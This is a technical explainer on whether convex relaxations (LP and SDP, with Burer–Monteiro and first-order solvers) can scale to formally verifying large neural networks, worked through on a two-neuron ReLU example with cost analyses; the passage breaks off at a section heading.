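# Can convex relaxation methods scale to the formal verification of frontier-sized neural networks?

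## Neural network verification and its convex relaxations

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. The property and the set together form the specification. Testing checks only a sample of the set, whereas a proof covers all of it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

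A specification has to be a mathematical statement, which excludes much of what people want from a network. For example, nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if somebody could, there would probably be no need for the network. People usually specify a narrower property, robustness, which requires that small changes to a picture never change its label.

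Frontier language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The number of cases that exact verification must check can double with each neuron, so convex relaxations are the main hope for verifying large networks. They replace the hard optimization problem in verification with an easier one that may fail to prove a true property but never proves a false one. The two main families are linear programs and semidefinite programs, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how they differ.

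### The smallest margin

A feed-forward network passes a list of input values through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. Here that function is the ReLU, which maps a number z to max(0, z). The ReLU outputs are the network's activations.

Suppose a classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest, and suppose label i is right for some picture. For each wrong label j, the verification problem is to

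minimize (score of i) − (score of j) over every input in the set.

The set is commonly a box (every pixel within ε of the original picture) or a ball (total Euclidean distance at most ρ). If the minimum is positive for every wrong label, this proves that no input in the set gets a wrong label. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, call the smallest of these minima the robustness margin. Testing particular inputs only gives values at or above this margin, so it can refute a specification but not prove one. A proof needs a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

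The running example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two activations:

x₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), x₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The output is x₃ + x₄. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced this small network in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* to compare relaxations, and Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) reuse it in *(DNN)²* for a newer one. If the specification is that the output stays below 2.6, the margin is 2.6 − (x₃ + x₄). Its minimum is 2.6 minus the largest possible output, so an upper bound on the output gives a lower bound on the margin.

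Each ReLU outputs the larger of zero and its argument, so the sum of the two is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these exceeds 2 on the box, and the input (1, 0) reaches 2. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the specification holds with a margin of 0.6.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every specification. Relaxations are sound but incomplete. In the example, a method is sound if the upper bound it returns is at least 2, but that bound proves the specification only if it is below 2.6. If a relaxation returns 3, the bound is correct, but the user still does not know whether the network is safe.

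In the annual competition for verification tools, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Even so, soundness is not fully settled in practice, because the mathematics treats a network as a function on real numbers, while computers round. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the organizers tightened their rules on this point. A counterexample now has to meet the input conditions exactly. If it meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001, it still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. They concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still be valid or invalid depending on the numerical details of how the network is run. Complete methods carry an extra risk because they rely on elaborate solvers whose heuristics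 can break soundness (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025).

### Why exact verification is hard

If we fix which ReLUs are on (passing their argument through) and which are off (returning zero), the network becomes linear, and a linear program can check whether any input with that pattern meets a given property. With k ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ such patterns. Katz and colleagues gave strong reason to doubt that there is a fast alternative to trying them all. They showed how to turn any formula of the satisfiability problem 3-SAT into a ReLU network and a property that some input meets exactly when the formula has a solution. Verification is therefore NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one.

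Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, mentions a shorter proof of NP-hardness. For any graph, we can build a network with an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex i. Its output is the sum, over all edges between vertices i and j, of ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output is convex in each input separately, so moving the inputs one at a time to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger output, never lowers it. When every input is 0 or 1, the output counts the edges whose two ends differ. The network's maximum output is therefore the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the vertices are split in two. Computing the maximum cut is NP-hard, so maximizing the output of a ReLU network is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

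Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, any relaxation that runs in polynomial time must therefore be arbitrarily loose on some networks. The paper also shows that the naive exact method, which visits every region of input space on which the network is linear, is essentially the best possible under a standard assumption (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). Its running time grows like w^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers of at most w neurons and d inputs.

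These results concern the worst case, but the hardness doesn't depend on weights lining up exactly. Under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, Soltanalian's main theorem shows that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs.

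### The triangle

For a ReLU with argument z and output x, the equation x = max(0, z) is equivalent to three conditions:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x(x − z) = 0.

The product forces x to equal either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The inequalities are linear, so all the difficulty comes from the product.

The linear programming (LP) relaxation throws the product away and puts a straight line in its place. Suppose z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU over that interval is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The LP relaxation adds the chord between the two ends as an upper limit,

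x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

so that the pair (z, x) may lie anywhere in the triangle with those three corners. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line on the whole interval and the relaxation loses nothing.

In the example both arguments range over [−2, 2], and the chord is x ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two chords gives

x₃ + x₄ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The relaxation attains the bound at the input (1, 0), where both arguments equal 1 and the triangles let each activation rise from its true value of 1 to 1.5. The LP value is therefore exactly 3, which gives a margin of −0.4, so the specification remains unproved even though it holds.

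The relaxation is loose because it treats each neuron separately. The chord is nearly exact for x₃ when x₁ + x₂ is close to 2 or −2, and for x₄ when x₁ − x₂ is close to either value. The two triangles don't account for the fact that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can't both be close to 2, since x₁ would then have to be close to 2, which is outside its range.

### The matrix of products

The semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues keeps the product condition but uses more variables. These are the entries of a 5 × 5 table P, which contains all pairwise products of the list (1, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), where the xᵢ are the network's values. The first row and column hold the list itself, and the other entries hold squares and cross-products. Every condition on the network is linear in the entries of P. For instance, x₃(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) = 0 means that the entry for x₃² equals the sum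 of the entries for x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. The input range −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 becomes x₁² ≤ 1, which limits one diagonal entry to at most 1.

A table of products of actual numbers has rank one, and that constraint is not convex. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently, the entries of P are the dot products of some vectors v₀, v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, so a vector replaces each number in the network. The value of x₁ is v₀·v₁, the component of v₁ along the unit vector v₀, and |v₁|² stands for its square. If all the vectors lie along v₀, they are ordinary numbers again and the relaxation is exact.

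The example can now be solved by hand. Write a = v₁ + v₂ and b = v₁ − v₂ for the vectors of the two ReLU arguments. The condition v₃·(v₃ − a) = 0 puts v₃ at a right angle to v₃ − a, so v₃ lies on the sphere with centre a/2 and radius |a|/2. The largest shadow that a point of this sphere casts on v₀ is (a·v₀ + |a|)/2. The same holds for v₄ and b. Adding the two, and using a + b = 2v₁,

x₃ + x₄ ≤ v₁·v₀ + (|a| + |b|)/2.

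The first term is at most 1. For the second, the parallelogram law gives |a|² + |b|² = 2|v₁|² + 2|v₂|² ≤ 4, so |a| + |b| ≤ 2√2. The bound is 1 + √2, about 2.414.

The relaxation reaches this value with the following vectors in the plane: v₀ = v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (1.207, 0.5) and v₄ = (1.207, −0.5), where 1.207 ≈ (1 + √2)/2. Then |v₃|² and v₃·a both equal 1.707, as the product condition requires, and the same holds for v₄ by symmetry. Both activations exceed their arguments, which are 1, and they sum to 2.414. The SDP margin is therefore about 0.19, so the SDP relaxation proves the specification that the LP relaxation could not.

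The remaining gap is visible in v₂, which has length one but a projection of zero onto v₀. The relaxation therefore allows x₂ to equal 0 while its square equals 1, which is impossible for any number.

The gain over the LP relaxation came from bounding the two ReLUs together. For a single ReLU with its argument in [−2, 2], the matrix gives the upper bound (z + |a|)/2. Since |a| is at most 2, this is the same chord as the triangle's, z/2 + 1. When the interval is not symmetric about zero, the matrix gives a looser bound than the triangle on a single ReLU. With two ReLUs, however, the matrix limits the lengths |a| and |b| jointly, whereas the triangles in effect allow each to reach 2.

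For deeper networks, Raghunathan and colleagues combine the same conditions for every layer in one large matrix. They also need a range [l, u] for every intermediate activation x, which they add as the constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Without these constraints, the relaxation left more than 90% of test images uncertified for their image classifiers.

### Bounds from multipliers

A proof does not require solving the relaxation to the last digit, and the reason is Lagrangian duality. Take the example's output and add terms that can never be negative when the network actually runs:

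L = x₃ + x₄ + (1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²) + x₃(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) + x₄(x₁ − x₂ − x₄).

For inputs in the box, the two brackets are at least zero, and the last two products vanish because they are the ReLU conditions. So L is at least as large as the true output. Now forget the network and let all four variables be any real numbers. With s = x₃ + x₄ and d = x₃ − x₄, completing the squares gives

L = 2.5 − (x₁ − s/2)² − (1 − s/2)² − ½(x₂ − d)².

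Hence L never exceeds 2.5, and neither does the output. This proves the specification, and a reader can check the proof by multiplying out.

The coefficients 1, ½, 1 and 1 in front of the added terms are Lagrange multipliers. They were chosen without any optimization, but the bound is valid for any multipliers as long as those on inequalities are nonnegative. Multipliers on equations may have either sign. Choosing (2 + √2)/4 and √2/4 for the two brackets and 1/√2 for each product lowers the bound to 1 + √2. This is the lowest bound any multipliers can give, because the best bound of this kind equals the SDP optimum.

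For some multipliers, L has no maximum over the real numbers, so the bound is infinite, which is valid but useless. Known limits on the activations can be used to make it finite. Chiu and Zhang assume that the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is at most R², and they loosen the bound by R² times the size of the most negative eigenvalue of a matrix built from the multipliers. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that a solver can stop as soon as its current multipliers prove the property. A solver that converges badly therefore produces weak bounds but no false proofs, at least in exact arithmetic.

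### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Most verifiers in use rely on bound propagation, which passes simple bounds through the network layer by layer, and never call a general LP solver. In the example, a forward sweep with interval arithmetic starts from inputs in [−1, 1] and finds both ReLU arguments in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic alone would then put each activation in [0, 2] and the output at most 4. A tighter method uses the ranges from the forward sweep to replace each ReLU with straight-line bounds, then substitutes backwards from the output. The sum x₃ + x₄ becomes (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, whose maximum on the input box is 3.

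Here the pass reproduces the LP optimum exactly. In a deeper network, some activations enter the next layer with a negative weight, so an upper bound on the output requires a lower bound on those activations. The method uses the line x ≥ αz as this lower bound, where any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Verifiers either choose these slopes by rule, as the original CROWN did, or tune them by gradient ascent, as its successor α-CROWN does (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SDP-CROWN*). The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which is well suited to graphics processors. The drawback is that the triangle relaxation is loose, and Chiu and Zhang report that on some networks no LP method that relaxes each neuron separately can overcome this looseness.

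The standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem according to whether a ReLU is on or off and bounds each case separately. The example can be split on x₃ first. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then x₃ is zero and the chord for x₄ gives at most 2, so this case is finished. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then x₃ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the chord for x₄ still allows a total of 3, at the input (1, 1). The split has not improved the bound in this case, so a second split, on x₄, is needed. The output then equals 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, both at most 2, which completes the proof after three cases.

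The method is complete if given enough splits, and α,β-CROWN, which combines it with bound propagation, won the 2026 competition. However, the number of cases can still grow exponentially. A tighter initial relaxation needs fewer splits or none, as in the example, which the SDP bound settled without splitting.

### Activations, parameters and the question of size

A network's size is usually given as its number of parameters, but the size of an SDP relaxation depends on n, the number of input values plus activations. The matrix has one row for each of these and one for the constant. In the example, n is 4. Chiu and Zhang consider a classifier for handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and 200 ReLUs. The network has some 159,000 weights, and its SDP matrix has about 986 rows and roughly a million entries, which they describe as already near the limit of the best general SDP solvers.

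Doubling the width of fully connected layers doubles the number of activations but quadruples the number of weights. The largest network in the experiments of Chiu and colleagues has 2.47 million parameters and 65,000 neurons, or 38 parameters per neuron. Parameter counts therefore overstate the size of the matrix, sometimes greatly. Language models complicate the comparison because they use the same weights to compute new activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so n grows with the length of the input while the parameter count stays fixed.

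Burer–Monteiro factorization can avoid optimizing over the full matrix by writing it as a thin matrix with r columns times its own transpose, and optimizing over the thin matrix instead. In the example, the optimal vectors lie in a plane, so a 5 × 2 table of coordinates describes the whole 5 × 5 matrix. With r = 10, the digit classifier needs about 10,000 numbers instead of nearly half a million distinct matrix entries. However, the factorized problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is not the optimum.

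As n grows, an SDP-based verifier can fail in three ways. The solver can run out of memory or time. A solver that uses less compute can stop early or at the wrong point, so that its multipliers yield a poor bound. The optimum of the relaxation can also move further from the true value, which even a perfect solver could not correct. Zhang and colleagues already see the standard SDP bound loosen as small random networks become wider and deeper. Whether semidefinite relaxations can reach frontier-sized models depends on which of these failures occurs first, and at what n.

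## Memory and computing cost of the solvers

Three kinds of solver can handle the SDP relaxation of a ReLU network. Interior-point methods work on the full matrix, Burer–Monteiro factorization works on a thin factor of it, and dual first-order methods search over only the multipliers. All three seek the same optimum, but they differ in how much memory and time they need and how much work it takes to turn their output into a valid bound.

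### Interior-point methods

An interior-point method starts from a matrix strictly inside the region that the constraints allow and takes Newton steps toward the optimum, typically a few dozen. Published estimates of its complexity differ widely. Zhang and colleagues give n³ operations per iteration, and Chiu and colleagues also call the complexity of SDP verifiers cubic. Dathathri and colleagues give n⁶ time and n⁴ memory, or about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations.

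Most of the disagreement comes from the number of constraints, m. Each Newton step solves a linear system with one unknown per constraint, so the solver stores an m × m matrix and factors it in about m³/3 operations. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) gives the relaxation in full, so the constraints are easy to count. Each ReLU contributes four: two inequalities, the product equation and the limit on its range. Each input contributes one, so m is at most about 4n. The n⁴ and n⁶ figures correspond to an m of about n²/2, which is the number of distinct entries in the SDP's matrix variable and therefore the most independent equations the SDP can have.

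For n = 10,000 the two counts give:

| | Standard relaxation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints m | 40,000 | 50 million |
| Memory for the Newton matrix (half of it, by symmetry, at 8 bytes per entry) | 6.4 gigabytes | 10 petabytes |
| Operations to factor it | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²² |

The 10-petabyte figure is therefore a worst case, and the standard relaxation needs less than a millionth of that.

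Even so, 10,000 activations are difficult for an interior-point method. Before factoring the Newton matrix, the solver has to assemble it, which takes up to order mn³ + m²n² operations, or n⁴ when m grows like n. Each ReLU constraint involves only products with one activation, and a solver that exploits this can reduce the assembly to order n³, but general-purpose solvers may not. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the commercial solver MOSEK on two nine-layer digit classifiers. MOSEK took 6,717 seconds per image with layers 100 neurons wide and 48,817 seconds, more than 13 hours, with layers 200 wide. Because n includes the 784 pixels, it grew by only about half, so the time rose roughly as n⁵. Earlier timings by Batten and colleagues on networks of the same shapes give a similar exponent. Two sizes are too few to establish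 an exponent, but running time in practice appears to grow much faster than n³.

A tighter relaxation can bring back the worst-case cost. The doubly non-negative relaxation of Zhang and colleagues requires every entry of its n × n matrix to be non-negative, which adds about n²/2 constraints. Their direct solve ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 inputs, 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons and 11 outputs. The formulation uses two variables per neuron, so the matrix has nearly 300 rows and more than 40,000 non-negativity constraints. Storing half of the Newton matrix then takes about 7 gigabytes, before the solver makes any working copies. The cost they quote, n³ per iteration, therefore fits the standard relaxation better than their own.

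Interior-point methods also need the allowed region to have an interior, and these relaxations can lack one. If a ReLU is off for every input in the set, its range is [0, 0] and its range constraint becomes x² ≤ 0. This forces a whole row of the matrix to zero, so the matrix's eigenvalues cannot all be strictly positive. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers this loss of the interior and includes a formulation that keeps the range constraints only for the input layer. That formulation avoids this particular problem but drops constraints that tighten the bound.

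### Splitting the matrix by layer

No constraint involves a product of activations from non-adjacent layers, so most entries of the matrix matter only through the requirement that it have no negative eigenvalues. Batten and colleagues therefore replace the matrix with a smaller one for each pair of adjacent layers. Each small matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and neighbouring matrices must agree on the products they share. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) treats the network as a chain of these overlapping pairs. For chains, a theorem guarantees that small matrices which agree on their overlaps can be combined into a full matrix without negative eigenvalues, so the optimum does not change.

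With L pairs of layers, each layer w neurons wide, splitting reduces the number of matrix entries from about (Lw)² to 4Lw². This saves a factor of L/4, which helps deep, narrow networks but does nothing for a network with one hidden layer. The number of entries still grows with the square of the width. Making neighbouring matrices agree also adds about w²/2 equations per shared layer, or 20,000 when w is 200. Batten and colleagues use a routine that merges some layers to balance smaller matrices against these extra constraints. To reduce computation, they also tried a version with only about w equations per shared layer, which gives a looser bound.

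On the classifier with layers 200 wide, they timed the full matrix at 19,698 seconds per image, the split version at 1,874 and the cheaper one at 131. Part of the gain comes from pruning. They add the triangle's upper limit to the SDP, which fixes any always-off neuron at exactly zero, so the solver can drop its row. In the newer experiments of Boyer and colleagues, the full matrix took 48,817 seconds and the split version took 906.

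Boyer and colleagues reduce the computation further in two ways. First, they remove neurons that are always on by substituting their linear formula into later layers. This creates products between distant layers, which the small matrices do not contain, so they replace those products with linear bounds, making the relaxation somewhat looser. Second, they combine all the wrong labels into one SDP, with an extra variable per label to mark the worst one. On a classifier with 100 labels, this took 2,091 seconds per image. Solving a separate SDP for each wrong label took 72,136 seconds on the single image they tried.

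The timings also confirm how much the number of constraints matters. Multiplying pairs of valid inequalities gives very many additional valid constraints. Adding a tenth of these products to the split version raised the time on the wider digit classifier from 906 to 12,184 seconds, although the matrices stayed the same size.

### The factorized problem

Burer–Monteiro factorization replaces the matrix X with UUᵀ, where U has n + 1 rows and r columns. UUᵀ never has negative eigenvalues, so the constraint that rules them out is no longer needed, and the number of unknowns falls from about n²/2 to about nr.

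Chiu and Zhang fix the first row of U, which corresponds to the constant, at (1, 0, …, 0). They split each other row into its first entry, which goes into u, and its remaining r − 1 entries, which go into V. The entries of u are the relaxed values of the inputs and activations, and V contains the parts of the vectors perpendicular to v₀. In the running example, the rows of U are the optimal vectors v₀ to v₄ found earlier, so u contains the first coordinates of v₁ to v₄ and V contains the second.

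For a picture x̂, a Euclidean radius ρ and a network with weights W and constants b, the factorized problem is to

minimize w·u_ℓ

subject to

‖u₁ − x̂‖² + ‖V₁‖² ≤ ρ²,

u_{k+1} ≥ 0, u_{k+1} ≥ W_k u_k + b_k,

diag[(u_{k+1} − W_k u_k − b_k) u_{k+1}ᵀ + (V_{k+1} − W_k V_k) V_{k+1}ᵀ] = 0,

together with an upper limit R² on the sum of the squares of all entries of U. The subscript k runs over the layers, ℓ is the last hidden layer, and w is the difference between the output weights of the right and the wrong label (the formula leaves out a constant). The third line is the ReLU product condition with vectors in place of numbers. If V is zero, the problem is the original verification problem.

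Since the factorized problem is not convex, the value that a solver reaches proves nothing by itself. The proof comes from the multipliers that the solver returns along with its solution. Let y stand for the multipliers on the inequalities, z for those on the equations, and z₀ for the multiplier on the equation that fixes the constant at 1. Chiu and Zhang set any negative entry of y to zero and collect everything except z₀ in a symmetric matrix S(y, z). For every X that satisfies the constraints,

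margin ≥ z₀ + ⟨S, X⟩,

where ⟨S, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Since X has no negative eigenvalues, ⟨S, X⟩ is at least λ_min(S), the smallest eigenvalue of S, times the sum of X's diagonal entries. That sum lies between 0 and R². If λ_min(S) is negative, ⟨S, X⟩ is therefore at least R²·λ_min(S), and otherwise it is at least zero. Hence

margin ≥ z₀ + R²·min(0, λ_min(S)).

In the running example, the diagonal sum is 1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄², which is at most 7 for any real input. Suppose a solver returns multipliers with z₀ = 0.19. If the smallest eigenvalue is −0.01, the correction is 0.07, which leaves a guaranteed margin of 0.12, and the specification holds. If the smallest eigenvalue is −0.03, the correction is 0.21, which exceeds z₀, and the proof fails.

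When the eigenvalue is too negative, its eigenvector gives a direction for improving the solution once a column is added to U. Chiu and Zhang start with r = 2 or more and repeat this step until the correction is negligible. In their experiments, r never had to exceed 10. The known guarantees that such a search reaches the optimum require r of order √n, which raises the number of unknowns to order n^1.5.

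On a laptop, the basic method took 20 to 30 seconds per image for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The solver needs more memory than the nr unknowns alone take up. Chiu and Zhang use knitro, a general-purpose interior-point code for nonlinear programs, so the method is not first-order. Knitro works with the derivatives of all the constraints, which in fully connected layers contain roughly r numbers for every weight. Memory therefore grows with the number of weights, even though n does not.

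Factorizing the doubly non-negative relaxation reduces the number of unknowns but leaves the roughly n²/2 inequalities in place. So many of these are active at once that the multipliers are no longer unique, and the solver may return multipliers that fail to prove a bound that others would prove. Zhang and colleagues search for better multipliers by solving another SDP, whose matrix is as large as the one the factorization was meant to avoid. They point out that the search can stop at the first multipliers that prove the bound, and they leave a scalable version to future work.

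### The dual first-order method

SDP-FO, the solver of Dathathri and colleagues, never represents the matrix X at all. It looks for good multipliers directly. The specification is that some function φ of the activations never exceeds zero, so the solver needs an upper bound on φ. It first rescales every input and activation so that its known range becomes [−1, 1]. Adding the constraints with multipliers λ gives a Lagrangian that is quadratic in the activations,

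L = c + g·x + ½ xᵀHx,

where c, g and H depend linearly on λ, apart from constants. With v = (1, x) and M the matrix that has 0 in its corner, g along its first row and column, and H in the rest, this becomes L = c + ½ vᵀMv.

Every entry of v lies in [−1, 1], so κᵢ(1 − vᵢ²) is never negative for any κᵢ ≥ 0. Adding half the sum of these terms gives

L ≤ c + ½ Σκᵢ − ½ vᵀ(D − M)v,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the κᵢ. If D − M has no negative eigenvalue, the last term can only lower the right-hand side, and dropping it leaves the bound c + ½ Σκᵢ. If the smallest eigenvalue is −t, the solver can raise every κᵢ by t, which lifts all the eigenvalues by t. The bound is then

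f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½ Σ(κᵢ + t), with t = max(0, −λ_min(D − M)).

The bound holds for any non-negative λ and κ. Dathathri and colleagues prove that its minimum equals the optimum of the original SDP relaxation, so the reformulation loses no tightness.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Bound propagation supplies a range for every activation.
2. The solver sets λ to zero and κ to a starting value that a formula gives in closed form.
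3. It estimates the smallest eigenvalue of D − M, and the eigenvector that goes with it, by the Lanczos method. This method multiplies a starting vector by the matrix again and again and finds the best combination of the resulting vectors.
4. It holds the eigenvector fixed and computes the gradient of f by automatic differentiation, as in ordinary network training.
5. It takes a gradient step on λ and κ, sets negative entries to zero, and returns to step 3.

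The saving comes from step 3, because Lanczos uses only products of D − M with a vector. M links adjacent layers through the network's own weights, so the solver can multiply by M without storing it, by passing the pieces of the vector forwards and backwards through the layers. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. With k Lanczos steps, the solver keeps k vectors of length about n. For 10,000 activations and 200 steps, that is 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes in single precision, on top of the weights.

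First-order methods need a large number of steps. Dathathri and colleagues allowed 15,000 gradient steps for fully connected networks and up to 150,000 for convolutional ones, and a single verification problem on a convolutional network could take three hours on a P100 GPU. These steps suit the hardware, though. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) compared GPUs with CPUs on 383 benchmark problems. The speed-up for matrix-vector products grew with the size of the problem, while the speed-up for the factorizations that interior-point methods rely on was inconsistent or close to zero. The benchmark matrices were sparse, however, and the dense blocks of a fully connected network should factor more efficiently.

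### The last eigenvalue

Linear memory is enough to search for a good bound but not to prove that it holds. The Lanczos method never underestimates the smallest eigenvalue, so any error makes the bound look better than it is. If the true eigenvalue is negative and lies δ below the estimate, t has to rise by δ in each of the n + 1 terms of f, which makes the valid bound worse by (n + 1)δ/2.

Dathathri and colleagues found an average difference of 0.14 between the Lanczos bound and the exact one for one convolutional network with about 10,000 activations. By the formula, this corresponds to an eigenvalue error δ of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The average distance between the verified bound and the best attack was 0.60, so a difference of 0.14 was tolerable. With a million activations, the same δ would give a difference of about 14. The factorized method has the same weakness, with R² in place of n/2,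 and R² also tends to grow with the number of activations.

Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final eigenvalue with a standard routine that decomposes the whole matrix. This took 5 minutes for the same network, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for 200 Lanczos steps. For an image decoder, also with about 10,000 activations, it took 2 hours, compared with 0.2 seconds. The solver needs the exact calculation only once, at the end, but the calculation's memory use grows with the square of the number of activations, and its running time grows with the cube. At 100,000 activations, the matrix alone would fill 80 gigabytes, and the 5-minute calculation would take three and a half days. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even one exact decomposition may be infeasible for larger models.

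Instead, they suggest using error bounds for Lanczos that hold with high probability, citing Kuczyński and Woźniakowski (1992). If Lanczos starts from a random vector, the chance that k steps miss the extreme eigenvalue by more than a fraction ε of the spread of eigenvalues is at most 1.648·√n·e^(−(2k−1)√ε). Suppose the spread is 1, n is 10,000 and the bound may lose at most 0.1. Then ε must be 2 × 10⁻⁵, and about 2,100 steps reduce the chance of a miss to one in a million, which still takes around a second to compute. Since ε has to shrink like 1/n, the number of steps grows roughly as √n, which is far better than n³. The resulting proof has a known, tiny probability of failing, and the formula assumes exact arithmetic.

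A fully rigorous check can also avoid the full decomposition. The proof only requires some t for which D − M + tI has no negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix. A Cholesky factorization, which writes a matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose, can confirm this because it breaks down if any eigenvalue is negative. A small addition to t covers rounding errors. The matrix S of Chiu and Zhang, which plays the same role as D − M, has non-zero blocks only within a layer, between adjacent layers, and in the row and column of the constant. Eliminating one layer at a time creates no non-zero blocks elsewhere. For L layers of width w, the check then takes order Lw³ operations and Lw² memory, compared with (Lw)³ and (Lw)² for the dense routine. Batten and colleagues use the same chain structure in their method, and this check applies it to the certificate. Both approaches remove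 most of the computation and memory added by depth, but not that added by width.

### Ranges for the intermediate activations

The solvers also rely on activation ranges, which take time to compute. CROWN gives narrower ranges than interval arithmetic, and Chiu and Zhang describe its computation as linear in the number of activations. This is correct for the number of backward passes, since CROWN substitutes backwards once from each neuron whose range is needed, but each pass runs through all the earlier weights. On the small digit classifiers, the whole calculation took 7 to 13 milliseconds per image.

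Finding the tightest ranges that the triangle relaxation allows requires solving linear programs for each hidden neuron. Chiu and Zhang report that the total computation is cubic in the number of activations. On the same networks, the verifier built on these linear programs took 8–20 seconds per image. Adding its ranges to the factorized SDP raised the SDP's time from 20–30 seconds to 38–218 seconds.

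The SDP relaxation could give even better ranges, but it would have to be solved twice per neuron, once for each end of the range. The second hidden layer of these classifiers would require solving 200 factorized problems. At 20 to 30 seconds each, they would take more than an hour per image, for a network with 200 ReLUs. Chiu and Zhang mention the idea but did not pursue it because it would take too much computation.

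## Theorems on whether low-rank solvers reach the optimum

Burer–Monteiro factorization makes the problem nonconvex, so a local solver may stop at a spurious local minimum, where no small change improves the solution but a better one exists elsewhere. As long as the bound is computed from the multipliers, a bad stopping point can make it looser but not invalid. Convergence theorems therefore matter for how many true specifications a verifier can prove, not for whether its proofs are correct.

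### A spurious minimum with four vectors

Much of the theory concerns the SDP relaxation of maximum cut, the graph problem from the earlier proof that verification is NP-hard. The relaxation assigns a unit vector to each vertex and minimizes the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times the dot product of its endpoints' vectors. This favors solutions in which those vectors point away from each other. Factorization with rank r restricts the vectors to r dimensions.

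O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound*, show how to build graphs on which local search gets stuck. Their smallest case has four vertices and r = 2. Suppose the vertices form a ring whose four edges have weight 2, and the two diagonals have weight 1. Place the vectors at

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (−1, 0), v₄ = (0, −1).

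The ring edges join vectors at right angles, so they contribute 0, while each diagonal contributes −1, for a total of −2. An optimal arrangement puts v₁ and v₃ at (1, 0) and v₂ and v₄ at (−1, 0). The diagonals then contribute +1 each and the ring edges −2 each, for a total of −6.

Local search cannot get from the first arrangement to the second. With p = v₁ + v₃ and q = v₂ + v₄, the total is

−2 + ½(|p|² + |q|²) + 2 p·q.

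In the first arrangement, p and q are both zero. Small moves in the plane make p nearly vertical and q nearly horizontal, so p·q is too small to outweigh the squares and the total cannot fall below −2.

The multipliers at this point give a lower bound on the optimum, although the value there, −2, is not one. With them, the total becomes ½⟨S, X⟩ − 2, where X contains the dot products of the vectors and S is the matrix of edge weights with 1 added to each diagonal entry. The smallest eigenvalue of S is −2 and the diagonal of X sums to 4, so the total is at least ½ × (−2) × 4 − 2 = −6. The bound is exact here because the graph is symmetric. In general, multipliers from a bad stopping point give a looser bound than the optimal ones.

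### The rank threshold

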